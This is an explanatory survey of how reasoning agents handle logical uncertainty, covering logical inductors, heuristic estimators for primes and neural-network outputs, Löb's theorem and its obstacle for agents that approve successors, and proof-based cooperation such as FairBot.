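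Models do much worse when they have to divide their effort between problems. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, each with a points value, and one token budget for the whole exam. A good strategy would spend tokens where they are likely to earn the most points, but the models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. On the 20-question exams, effort had a correlation of −0.48 with a question's position but only 0.11 with its points value. The five open-weight models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the short exams but only 40% in the long ones. When told to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it to the more valuable questions.

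These models used more tokens on harder questions, but the effect weakened as the exams got longer. Fan and colleagues infer that a model keeps reasoning once it has started a difficult problem, rather than allocating more tokens to it in advance. The tests covered open models of up to 32 billion parameters and two versions of DeepSeek-V4, so stronger systems may do better.

Agents seem to do better when they choose what to compute as an explicit step. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly decides which piece of work is worth doing next. With three frontier models on four benchmarks, this agent beat direct control in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, and it often kept improving with larger budgets after direct control had levelled off. It also used more of its allowed budget, so part of its advantage may come from doing more computation rather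 than choosing it better.

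## How can an agent be uncertain about mathematics and logic?

A bookmaker charges 0.40 for a ticket that pays 1 if the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is a 1, and nothing if it is a 0. Every known way of calculating the digit takes more steps than any computer could ever perform. In the binary digits of π calculated so far, 0s and 1s appear about equally often. A sensible agent therefore has a credence of one half that the digit is a 1, values the ticket at 0.50 and buys it. If it bought a thousand such tickets on different remote digits, it would spend 400 and could expect to get back about 500.

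Probability theory assumes logical omniscience, so it rules out this credence. Under the theory, an agent should buy the ticket if the digit is a 1 and refuse it if the digit is a 0, but an agent that doesn't know the digit can't follow that rule.

Conditionalisation does not explain how the agent could find out, either. Suppose someone knows exactly which program a computer is running but not what it will print. If the output depends on a coin toss they did not see, they have to look at the coin and conditionalise on what they see. If the program prints a digit of π, they can work out the answer by thinking, with no new observation to conditionalise on. Uncertainty that could be removed by thinking alone is called logical uncertainty.

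### Early proposals

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces the problem back at least to I. J. Good, who in 1950 suggested a weaker form of coherence for reasoners with limited time. The philosopher Ian Hacking made a related proposal in 1967. Ordinary coherence says that if A implies B, an agent must be at least as confident of B as of A. Weaker versions apply this rule only once the agent has proved the implication. They allow an agent that has not calculated the digit of π to have a credence of one half, but also a credence of 0.99. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what the credence should be before there is a proof.

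Philosophers of science came to the same problem from a different direction. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity implies this shift, and physicists took it as strong evidence for the new theory. Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that a Bayesian cannot do so. An agent that is already certain of the evidence E has Cr(E) = 1, and then

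$$Cr(H \mid E) = Cr(H)$$

so E can no longer support any hypothesis. This is the problem of old evidence.

Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that physicists learned a logical fact in 1915, that relativity implies the shift. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.1 in relativity, and thinks there is a 0.9 probability that a correct theory of gravity would imply the known shift and a 0.05 probability that an incorrect one would happen to imply it. When the agent learns that relativity implies the shift, its credence in relativity rises to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045), or two thirds. This seems to be the right sort of answer, but it requires the agent to have been unsure what its own theory implied, which a coherent agent cannot be. In 1990, Ellery Eells found flaws in both Garber's argument and Hacking's proposal.

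Two later proposals dealt with arithmetic directly. The logician Haim Gaifman suggested in 2004 that an agent need be coherent only among the sentences it is considering, and only as far as its limited ability to deduce allows. In 2012 Abram Demski described a prior over whole mathematical theories. A random process builds each theory by starting with the axioms of arithmetic and drawing further sentences, with simpler ones more likely. It keeps each sentence unless it contradicts those already kept. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that this process includes it. No program can always tell whether a sentence contradicts the others, but as a program searches longer for contradictions, its estimates approach a coherent set of credences.

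Coherence in the limit is a weak requirement, however. A program could give every sentence a credence of 0, search through all possible proofs, and raise a sentence's credence to 1 whenever it found a proof of that sentence. It would end up with a credence of 1 in exactly the theorems, but it would be useless for betting on anything still unproved.

### Why no program is fully coherent

No program can take an arbitrary sentence of arithmetic and immediately print a coherent credence in it. If one existed, we could write a second program, D, that runs it on the sentence "D prints 1". (Standard techniques let a program refer to its own code.) D would then print 0 if the credence was above one half, and 1 otherwise.

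D finishes in either case, so we can prove in arithmetic what it printed by following its steps. If the credence was above one half, the sentence is provably false and should have had a credence of 0. Otherwise it is provably true and should have had a credence of 1. Putnam used the same trick against computable predictors.

The problem arises even without claims about infinity, because the argument uses only a finite calculation. Any agent that computes its credences will be incoherent about some program that it could simply run. It can only improve its credences over time, and even this has limits. Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no computable process can approach credences that meet all three of these conditions: they are at least weakly coherent, they avoid certainty about any statement that has been neither proved nor disproved, and they become certain of each true general law as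 the agent checks its instances.

### A market in sentences

De Finetti required that no bookmaker could offer an agent a set of bets that guaranteed it a loss, known as a Dutch book. A bookmaker can make a Dutch book against an agent betting on a digit of π only if he knows the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute therefore required only that nobody could exploit the agent by a method that a computer could carry out in reasonable time.

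A logical inductor is an agent that sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence and revises its prices every day. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, so a price of 0.75 represents a credence of 0.75. The agent must buy or sell shares at its own prices. A slow deductive process adds sentences to a list of established truths. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The sentences can also be about what programs do. In an example from *Math for AI safety*, an agent needs to assign a credence to the claim that an unfamiliar program will cooperate with it before any proof is available.

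A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy is a formula that turns the prices so far, including today's, into orders to buy and sell. For example, one strategy compares the price of a sentence with that of its double negation, then buys the cheaper one and sells the other. The formula must be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices makes only a tiny change in the orders. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to produce its strategy for day n is at most some polynomial in n, such as n² or n¹⁰.

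The value of a trader's shares is uncertain while sentences remain unsettled, so the theory values them in every plausible world. A world assigns true or false to each sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything on that day's list true and treats words such as "and" and "not" correctly. A plausible world may still contain a contradiction that nobody has uncovered. If $T_i$ is what the trader bought and sold on day i, including the cash it paid or received, its possible net worths are

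$$\Big\{\, W\big(T_1 + \cdots + T_n\big) \;:\; n \geq 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n \,\Big\}$$

The trader exploits the market if these numbers have a lower limit but no upper limit, which means it can make unlimited profit at limited risk. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

For example, suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem reaches the list on day 20, the trader's worst possible net worth is −9.50, on day 19. On day 20 each of its 20 shares is worth 1, so it is ahead by 10. It gains another 0.50 every day after that, so it exploits the market.

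A trader can also profit from sentences that will never be proved or disproved. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but prove neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 0.20 and ten of B at 0.30, spending 5 in total. Once "A or B" has been proved, at least one of A and B is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10. If the trader can keep doing this, it exploits the market.

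### How to set the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues show that a program can set such prices even though there are infinitely many efficient traders and each sees the prices before placing its orders. Their program uses two subroutines, a market maker that can defeat any single trader and a trading firm that combines all the traders into one.

The market maker knows the trader's formula, so it can work out what the trader would order at any price. For one sentence, let T(p) be the number of shares the trader would buy at price p, with negative numbers for sales. The market maker considers the adjustment

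$$p \;\mapsto\; \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ p + T(p))\big)$$

which raises the price if the trader wants to buy and lowers it if the trader wants to sell, but keeps it between 0 and 1. It then looks for a price that this adjustment leaves alone. If a trader would buy 0.6 − p shares, that price is 0.6, where it buys nothing. If a trader always buys one share whatever the price, the price is 1, and the trader pays 1 for something that can never be worth more than 1. In general, at such a price the trader buys only at 1, sells only at 0, or does not trade, so it cannot profit in any world.

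For many sentences at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist as long as the trader's formula is continuous. Without continuity, suitable prices might not exist. For example, if a trader buys one share whenever the price is below 0.50 and otherwise sells one, the adjustment moves every price below 0.50 to 1 and every other price to 0, so no price stays put. The exact solution may not be a fraction that a computer can write down, so the market maker tries fractions one after another until it finds prices at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n. Over all the days, the trader gains at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.

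The trading firm lists every efficient trader by pairing each possible program with each possible time limit. It makes copies of trader number k with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and scales down any trade that could cost a copy more than its budget in some plausible world. The copy with budget b gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), and trader k joins on day k. The weighted losses of all the copies can never exceed

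$$\sum_{k}\sum_{b} 2^{-k-b}\,b = 2$$

Suppose that some efficient trader exploited the market. Its losses would have a limit, so one of its copies would have a large enough budget to trade exactly as it does. That copy's profits would be unlimited even after the firm multiplied them by a tiny weight, and the other copies could together lose at most 2, so the firm's profits would also be unlimited. But each day the market maker sets prices against the firm's combined strategy, which keeps the firm's total profit below 1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

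The weights play a similar role to a Bayesian prior, but a trader does not have to be a complete hypothesis. It can specialise in one pattern, such as multiples of three, and make no trades on other sentences.

### What the prices come to reflect

Nearly all the theorems about logical inductors are proved by showing that if the prices lacked some good property, an efficient trader could make unlimited money from the flaw.

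The simplest result is that the price of each sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60, a trader could buy one share low, sell it high and gain at least 0.20 each time. The trader must cap the number of shares it holds, because if it kept buying more in each cycle, its risk could grow without limit.

The limiting prices are also coherent. The price of every theorem approaches 1, since a trader could otherwise keep buying a proved sentence at a discount. If A and B cannot both be true, the limiting price of "A or B" is the sum of their limiting prices, because a trader could profit from any difference. Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute have limiting prices strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of such a sentence fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share at 0.50, another at 0.25, and so on. It would never spend more than 1 in total but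 would own an unlimited number of shares, all of which might be worth 1.

Logical inductors improve on a program that waits for proofs because they satisfy a property called provability induction. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however long the theorems take to prove. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. The sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, but confirming it means running the program, which might take until day 2ⁿ. If the price on day n kept falling below 0.90, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for confirmation and gain at least 0.10, so the prices must come to reflect the pattern. For n = 50, confirmation would be more than a quadrillion days away, but an inductor that has learned the pattern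 by day 50 already prices the sentence near 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them. Although the price of each instance approaches 1, a logical inductor does not converge to certainty about the general law that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. The law has no proof, so its limiting price stays below 1.

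An inductor can also learn how sentences relate before it can determine which are true. In the example, the prices of "it outputs 0", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" on input n will sum to nearly 1 on day n. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, and the groups are easy to write down, the seven prices in each group will eventually sum to about 3.

### Two kinds of digit

Some sequences of sentences have no pattern that anyone can find in time. A sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every efficient rule for selecting sentences from it, a fraction p of the selected sentences are true in the long run. These rules may use the market's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of the nth sentence on day n then approaches p. Savage asked for this kind of behaviour in 1967.

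Whether digits of π are pseudorandom in this sense depends on how far out they are. An efficient trader has time to calculate the nth digit by day n, so it can always buy the true sentence of the pair "the nth digit is 1" and "the nth digit is 0". These true sentences form a sequence of theorems that can be generated efficiently, so by provability induction the inductor must price the nth digit correctly on day n once n is large enough. The trader can't calculate the digit at position Ackermann(n, n) by day n, because the Ackermann function grows too fast. On the usual definition, Ackermann(3, 3) is 61 and Ackermann(4, 4) is 2^(2^(2^65,536)) − 3.

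| Sentence for day n | What an efficient trader can do by day n | Price on day n, for large n |
|---|---|---|
| The nth binary digit of π is 1 | Calculate the digit | Near 1 or 0, whichever is correct |
| The 10ⁿth binary digit of π is 1 | Guess, as far as anyone knows | Near ½ |
| The Ackermann(n, n)th binary digit of π is 1 | Guess, as far as anyone knows | Near ½ |

In each row, the price of any particular sentence eventually moves to 0 or 1, because a finite calculation determines every digit. The bookmaker's digit appears in the table twice, as case 10¹⁰⁰ of the top row and case 100 of the middle one. A well-behaved inductor should therefore price it at about one half on day 100 and correctly by day 10¹⁰⁰, as a sensible bettor with growing resources would.

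An agent can price sentences correctly and still look badly calibrated. Suppose one sentence depends on the Ackermann(1, 1)th digit, the next ten on the Ackermann(2, 2)th, the next hundred on the Ackermann(3, 3)th, and so on. After four such clusters, 1,000 of the 1,111 sentences share a truth value, so at least 90% of all the sentences are true or at least 90% are false. An agent that priced every sentence at one half would have made no mistake, but the observed frequency of true sentences would be far from one half. A stronger version of the pseudorandomness theorem covers this case by testing frequencies only on sentences far enough apart for the agent to learn the truth of one before it prices the next.

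### Why nobody bets with it

These theorems hold only for large n, and how large is not specified. If all of a logical inductor's prices on day 100 were changed to 0.99, it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit from one day of bad prices. The theory therefore gives no guarantee about the bookmaker's ticket or any other single question on a given day.

Adding deadlines cannot fix this. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and margin, a day by which the sentence's price must be within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then test whether any sentence was a theorem by waiting until either a proof appeared or the price missed a deadline. The price of a non-theorem has a limit below 1, so it would eventually miss one. But logicians have proved that a general test for provability is impossible.

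The algorithm is also extremely slow, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical". To check a list of prices, the market maker works through every way of assigning true and false to the sentences that the firm trades, and each extra sentence can double the number of ways. The algorithm also spreads its effort over everything and cannot concentrate on the one question an agent needs to answer, so an agent would need a separate method for deciding what to think about. Proposed decision rules built on logical inductors have further problems.

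Critics argued in 2026 that the criterion itself is at fault because it demands too much of a reasoner with limited resources. A sensible reasoner would learn that every decimal digit of 1/3 is a 3 and that the digits of π look random. It would then give each possible value of a digit of π a probability of 1/10 until it had a reason to calculate that digit. An inductor must instead come to predict the nth digit of π correctly by day n, for every large n. It also can't save effort by ignoring obscure traders, because even a tiny share of an unlimited profit is unlimited.

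The example about π is a little unfair, since an ordinary calculation can find the digit by day n. But the general complaint seems right. An inductor has to keep up with every polynomial-time calculation on every subject, whether or not anyone needs the answer, and polynomial time is a generous limit. A trader that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on day n counts as efficient, although it would need 10¹⁰⁰ steps on day 10. Garrabrant and colleagues note that stricter limits on the traders' time would give a faster but less capable inductor. The critics suggest protecting the prices only against traders with short programs, but this is only a suggestion so far.

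### Assume independence, then look for structure

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, try to formalize one way mathematicians make good guesses about unproved claims. If an agent has estimates for the probabilities of A and B and knows nothing about how they are related, it multiplies them to estimate the probability that both are true. When it notices a connection, it corrects the estimate.

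They illustrate this with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x below a million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs.

But the two numbers are not independent. If x is odd, so is x + 2, so both are odd half the time instead of a quarter of the time, which doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 reduces the estimate by a quarter, because the chance that neither number is divisible by 3 is 1/3, while independence would make it 4/9. Other primes have smaller effects.

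| Structure taken into account | Correction | Estimated pairs below a million |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 6,250 |
| Divisibility by 2 | × 2 | 12,500 |
| Divisibility by 3 | × 3/4 | 9,400 |
| Divisibility by 5 | × 15/16 | 8,800 |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | × 0.94 | 8,250 |

The actual number is 8,169, so the final estimate is within 1%. The first correction was valid but made the estimate worse, moving it from about 1,900 too low to about 4,300 too high. Christiano and colleagues expect valid corrections to make estimates worse sometimes with any good method.

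A missed connection can cause a much larger error. The same starting assumption predicts, with probability 1, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. These probabilities account for chance variation, but not for the possibility that the agent has overlooked something.

To make the method precise, Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator. This is a program that takes a mathematical quantity X and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. A proof checker gives a verdict only when it has a valid proof, whereas the estimator always returns a number, even with no arguments at all. They list six properties it should have:

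- Its estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- It respects proofs, so that a proof that X is at least 0 prevents a negative estimate.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- It multiplies its estimates for X and Y if it has no reason to think they are related.

Simple candidates are easy to rule out. Suppose an estimator takes the midpoint between the tightest proven lower and upper bounds on a quantity, and let A and B be two bits that are too hard to calculate. The estimator assigns one half to each of the four possible combinations of A and B, so its estimates sum to 2. They should sum to 1, because exactly one combination is correct. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

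A good estimator would treat the bookmaker's digit as equally likely to be 0 or 1 until somebody offered an argument about it, so it would answer the single question that a logical inductor leaves open. The difficulty is to recognise good arguments without also accepting spurious ones. Christiano and colleagues sampled from a list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three quarters of the problems. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they had no formal standard and were judging their own arguments.

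### A test on random neural networks

The average output of a neural network is also a mathematical fact. Given the network's weights and the distribution of its inputs, the average is as definite as a digit of π, but usually impractical to calculate exactly. People normally estimate it by running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates the average without running the network on any inputs.

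They studied multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple function to each sum, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They drew the weights at random, then kept them fixed and estimated the network's average output over inputs from a standard normal distribution.

A single ReLU shows why sampling can be wasteful. If its input follows a standard bell curve, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average over 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06. A full network has no such exact formula, because the numbers in later layers depend on one another and no longer follow a bell curve.

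The method, cumulant propagation, summarises the numbers in each layer by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Higher orders measure departures from a bell curve and more complicated dependence among several units. The program calculates how each layer changes the cumulants up to a chosen order K and ignores most of the rest. Any cumulant that mixes independent quantities is zero, so ignoring high orders amounts to presuming that there is no further dependence.

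In a network with n units per layer, the covariance between two different units is typically at most about 1/√n, but a unit is perfectly correlated with itself. That correlation is too strong to ignore, so Wu and colleagues separately handle terms in which the same unit appears more than once. When they removed this adjustment and a related one, the error no longer shrank as the network got wider.

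With the adjustments, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Wu and colleagues proved that, for polynomial functions and a fixed number of layers, the best version reaches a squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε², so the new method is faster by a factor of about n. The result requires ε² to be at most about 1/n².

They then tested ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, and checked the estimates against averages over about 17 billion samples. With two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the method's squared error was around 1,000 times lower than that of sampling with the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers it was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Sampling that spreads its inputs out evenly improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to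 10. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current program spends most of its running time on steps that contribute little to that count, so its advantage in actual time is less clear.

The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last function in a network with four hidden layers so that the average output became the probability that a number exceeds 3. Sampling could use 5,695 inputs for the same amount of arithmetic as their estimate. If the event has a probability of about two in a million, that sample will almost certainly contain no examples of it, giving an estimate of zero. The new method had a relative error of under 30% at that probability, and it beat all the alternatives until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695. This matters for safety because a network might never encounter a rare disaster in ordinary training,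 but training on estimates like these could still teach it to avoid one.

No one yet knows whether any such method can match sampling when networks get very deep, or when the required accuracy keeps rising but the width stays fixed. Wu and colleagues favour the bold conjecture that reasoning about a system's structure can always match or beat any other way of estimating its behaviour, provided the reasoner knows how the system's parameters were chosen. They point out that, if true, this would let us estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

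Trained networks are the most important open case, since the networks people use are trained, not random. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a larger random one, using their estimates in place of samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, probably because training makes the weights depend on one another, so the assumption that they are independent becomes less accurate as the network learns. Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights of a trained network as part structure and part noise, and expect that separating the two will require access to its training history.

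## Can an agent reason about, and trust, its own reasoning?

An agent can be uncertain about its own calculations. A chess program considering a move needs some idea of how well it will play ten moves later, but it has no time to work out those later moves now. An agent that learns, edits its own code or builds a successor has the same problem, because it must judge reasoning that it has not carried out and, if the successor is much faster, could not carry out. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff with the "Vingean Principle", named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, which holds that a theory of trust must allow for an agent that cannot predict what the agent it trusts will do.

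It is surprisingly hard for an agent to remain consistent while believing that its own conclusions are generally correct, even though this is the obvious way for it to trust its reasoning.

Let L be the sentence "this agent's credence in L is below one half". Suppose the agent knows its own credences exactly and reasons correctly from them. If its credence in L is below one half, L is true and its credence should be 1. If its credence is one half or higher, L is false and its credence should be 0. No credence is stable, so an agent that can express sentences like L cannot both know its credences exactly and reason correctly from them.

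### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Logicians found a similar problem with proofs. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to code sentences and proofs as numbers, so that a system of arithmetic can express claims about what it can prove. The notation □P means "P is provable in this system". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that if such a system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then it cannot prove that it is consistent.

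A system is sound if everything it proves is true. To affirm its own soundness, a system would have to prove "if P is provable, then P" for every sentence P. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that it can do this only for sentences it can already prove:

$$\text{if the system proves } \Box P \to P, \text{ then it proves } P$$

Gödel's theorem is the case where P is "0 = 1". The statement "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" means that 0 = 1 is not provable, so a system that proved its own consistency would also prove 0 = 1.

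*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) gives the proof in twelve lines, which reduce to five steps. The proof assumes that the system proves "if P is provable, then P".

1. Construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Gödel's coding makes this possible.
2. Reason inside the system, and suppose that S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then P" is provable too. It is also provable that S is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. Together these make P provable.
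3. The system has now shown that if S is provable, then P is provable. By the starting assumption, P is then true. So if S is provable, then P.
4. But that is what S says, so the system has proved S.
5. The system can check this proof, so it can prove that S is provable. By step 3, it can therefore prove P.

### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied this to an agent that acts only on proofs. Suppose the robot at the bridge may take an action only if it has proved that the action won't lead to any bridge collapsing under a robot. It could build a successor with a faster processor, the same axioms and the same rule. Before switching the successor on, it would have to prove that every bridge the successor crosses will hold.

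The robot cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, because it cannot prove that the successor will cross only bridges that will hold. The natural argument is that the successor crosses a bridge only if the system proves that the bridge will hold, and that whatever the system proves is true. The second claim asserts that the robot's own system is sound. By Löb's theorem, the robot can prove "if it is provable that this bridge will hold, then it will hold" only for bridges it can already prove will hold, and it has never seen most of the bridges its successor will come to.

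The obstacle also applies to the robot's own future. *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that most agents with a strict safety rule of this kind would want to destroy themselves, because they cannot prove they will be safe later.

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that T₀ is sound, let T₂ be T₁ plus the assumption that T₁ is sound, and so on. A robot that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and the hundredth successor, which uses T₀, cannot approve a successor of its own.

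Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found endless chains of agents in which each agent can approve the next and none falls below a fixed level of strength. In one of these, Marcello's waterfall, the agent must still change itself at every step, so it never trusts an exact copy of itself.

### A button that nobody presses

In a thought experiment, each agent in an endless line can press a button or leave it to the next. All that matters is that somebody presses it eventually. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will.

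In the procrastination paradox, a sequence of agents shares the goal of having a button pressed at some point. The first agent reasons that the second will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will. If it trusts the second agent's proofs, it can conclude that the button will be pressed either way, so it leaves the button alone. Each later agent reasons the same way about its successor, so nobody ever presses the button, although every agent has "proved" that somebody will. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to trusting a successor's proofs, but an agent that gets around it by trusting too freely may put off its goal for ever.

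In the discussion of the post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one reader objected that no real agent has an infinite line of successors. A deadline would solve the problem, because the last agent would have to press the button and the others could count on that. Impatience would also solve it. If each step of delay cut the value of pressing by a tenth, a later agent could achieve at most 0.9 of what the first could, so the first would press at once whatever it believed about the others. The problem remains for goals with neither a deadline nor a discount. The post's defenders add that a person sees immediately that the button needs pressing, even in the infinite case, so a theory that doesn't reach this conclusion has not captured how people reason.

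*Vingean Reflection* lists two constructions that avoid both Löb's theorem and procrastination, but neither is fully satisfying. In one, model polymorphism, an agent trusts exact copies of itself for only some of its goals. For example, it trusts a copy's future decisions but not the copy's decision about what to do now.

### Acting on what is assertible

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) starts with an easier task than approving a successor. A machine is allowed to act once it has verified a sentence A. In four situations, it seems to have enough information to act but cannot.

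| Situation | What the machine has proved |
|---|---|
| An assistant with the same axioms reports that it has proved A | A is provable |
| The machine knows how to construct a proof of A, but the proof is too long to write out | A is provable |
| A is a claim about every whole number | Each instance of A is provable |
| The machine has proved a mixed claim | Either A is true or A is provable |

A simple remedy is to let "A is provable" count as permission too, but this handles only the first two situations. Ignoring every mention of provability would be too crude. Arithmetic proves that if its own consistency is provable, then 0 = 1 is provable. Without the mentions of provability, this becomes "if arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

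Weaver instead adds the term "assertible" to the machine's language. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. The axioms let the machine infer "A is assertible" from A, but not A from "A is assertible". Weaver shows that the extended system can prove that everything it proves is assertible. The machine then needs one more rule, that whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. In the fourth situation, A is assertible if it is true and also if it is provable, so the machine may act.

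The sentence "this sentence is not assertible" causes no contradiction here. The machine can refute it, but cannot conclude from this that the sentence is assertible. Ordinary logic would allow that step, so Weaver uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or false.

Weaver's rule also solves the notebook problem in *Vingean Reflection*. An agent that has run out of memory writes a theorem in a notebook and reads it a week later. It knows that it must have proved the theorem, but Löb's theorem prevents it from concluding that the theorem is true. Weaver's rule lets it act on the theorem anyway.

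Whether the machine can safely trust itself depends on its axioms. Weaver gives the example of arithmetic plus the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent". These axioms are consistent with each other, but the extended system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Everything follows from 0 = 1, so the machine would have permission to do anything.

Weaver finds it much harder to delegate actions than proofs. A machine can check that an assistant's result permits a particular action, but to let a successor act alone, it has to approve all the successor's judgements in advance. Weaver's solution gives each agent *i* a number κᵢ that is one greater than its successor's. Agent *i* may act if it can prove that success is assertible to degree κᵢ, where degree 2 means that it is assertible that success is assertible, and so on. Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease for ever, but it is consistent to assume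 that the κᵢ do, because a proof of a contradiction could use only a finite part of the sequence, and any finite part is possible. Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard" and doubts that the problem has a standard solution.

### Knowledge that is always true

Ahrenbach argues that Löb's theorem also undermines the standard logics of knowledge and belief. In S5, the most common logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, and an agent that does not know something knows that it does not. It follows that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. If the logic also allows self-referential sentences, Löb's proof works with "known" in place of "provable". The agent knows "if P is known, then P" for every P, because this is an axiom, so by Löb's theorem it knows every P, including the false ones. KD45, the usual logic of belief, requires an agent's beliefs to be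 consistent, but with self-reference this requirement leads the agent to believe a contradiction.

Ahrenbach proposes two "Löb-safe" logics. They allow self-reference and keep the rule that knowledge is always true, so they must drop the rule that an agent that knows something knows that it knows it.

Defenders of the standard logics can reply that these logics do not normally contain self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach answers that they often do, because common knowledge is usually defined by a sentence such as "P, and everybody knows this sentence". This answer is not very convincing, because Löb's sentence, unlike the common-knowledge sentence, uses its own provability as the condition of an "if", and S5 with common knowledge is consistent. But a machine that can read its own code and do arithmetic can construct Löb's sentence, so it does face the problem.

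### Changes that come with proofs

The Löbian obstacle arises when an agent approves a successor because the successor's reasoning is generally sound. The agent can avoid it by proving something directly about the successor's code, since that proof does not depend on the successor's proofs being true. For example, the robot might prove that the new motors can never exceed a certain speed, whatever the successor concludes.

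Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design, the Gödel machine, rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) calls this proof requirement a proof-carrying gate. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in verification and language models makes self-modifying programs worth reconsidering, provided each modification carries a proof.

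Some critics go further and say the obstacle matters little in practice, since programmers routinely prove useful facts about programs even though no general method can prove every such fact. They have a point about fixed properties such as a speed limit. But the robot's successor must also judge unfamiliar bridges correctly, and the robot cannot prove in advance that it will without relying on the successor's reasoning.

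### Cooperation by proof

Löb's theorem can also be useful. Suppose two programs that can read each other's code play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each must cooperate or defect (betray the other). A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect if its opponent's code contained a single extra comment. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

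Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Let P be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If P is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate, which makes P true. This implication, "if P is provable, then P", is itself provable in arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable too, so both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

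FairBot cooperates with other versions of itself even if they are written in another programming language, and sometimes even if they use a different proof system. As long as arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it, so no opponent can exploit it. However, it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it could safely defect. A variant called PrudentBot defects against that program but still cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

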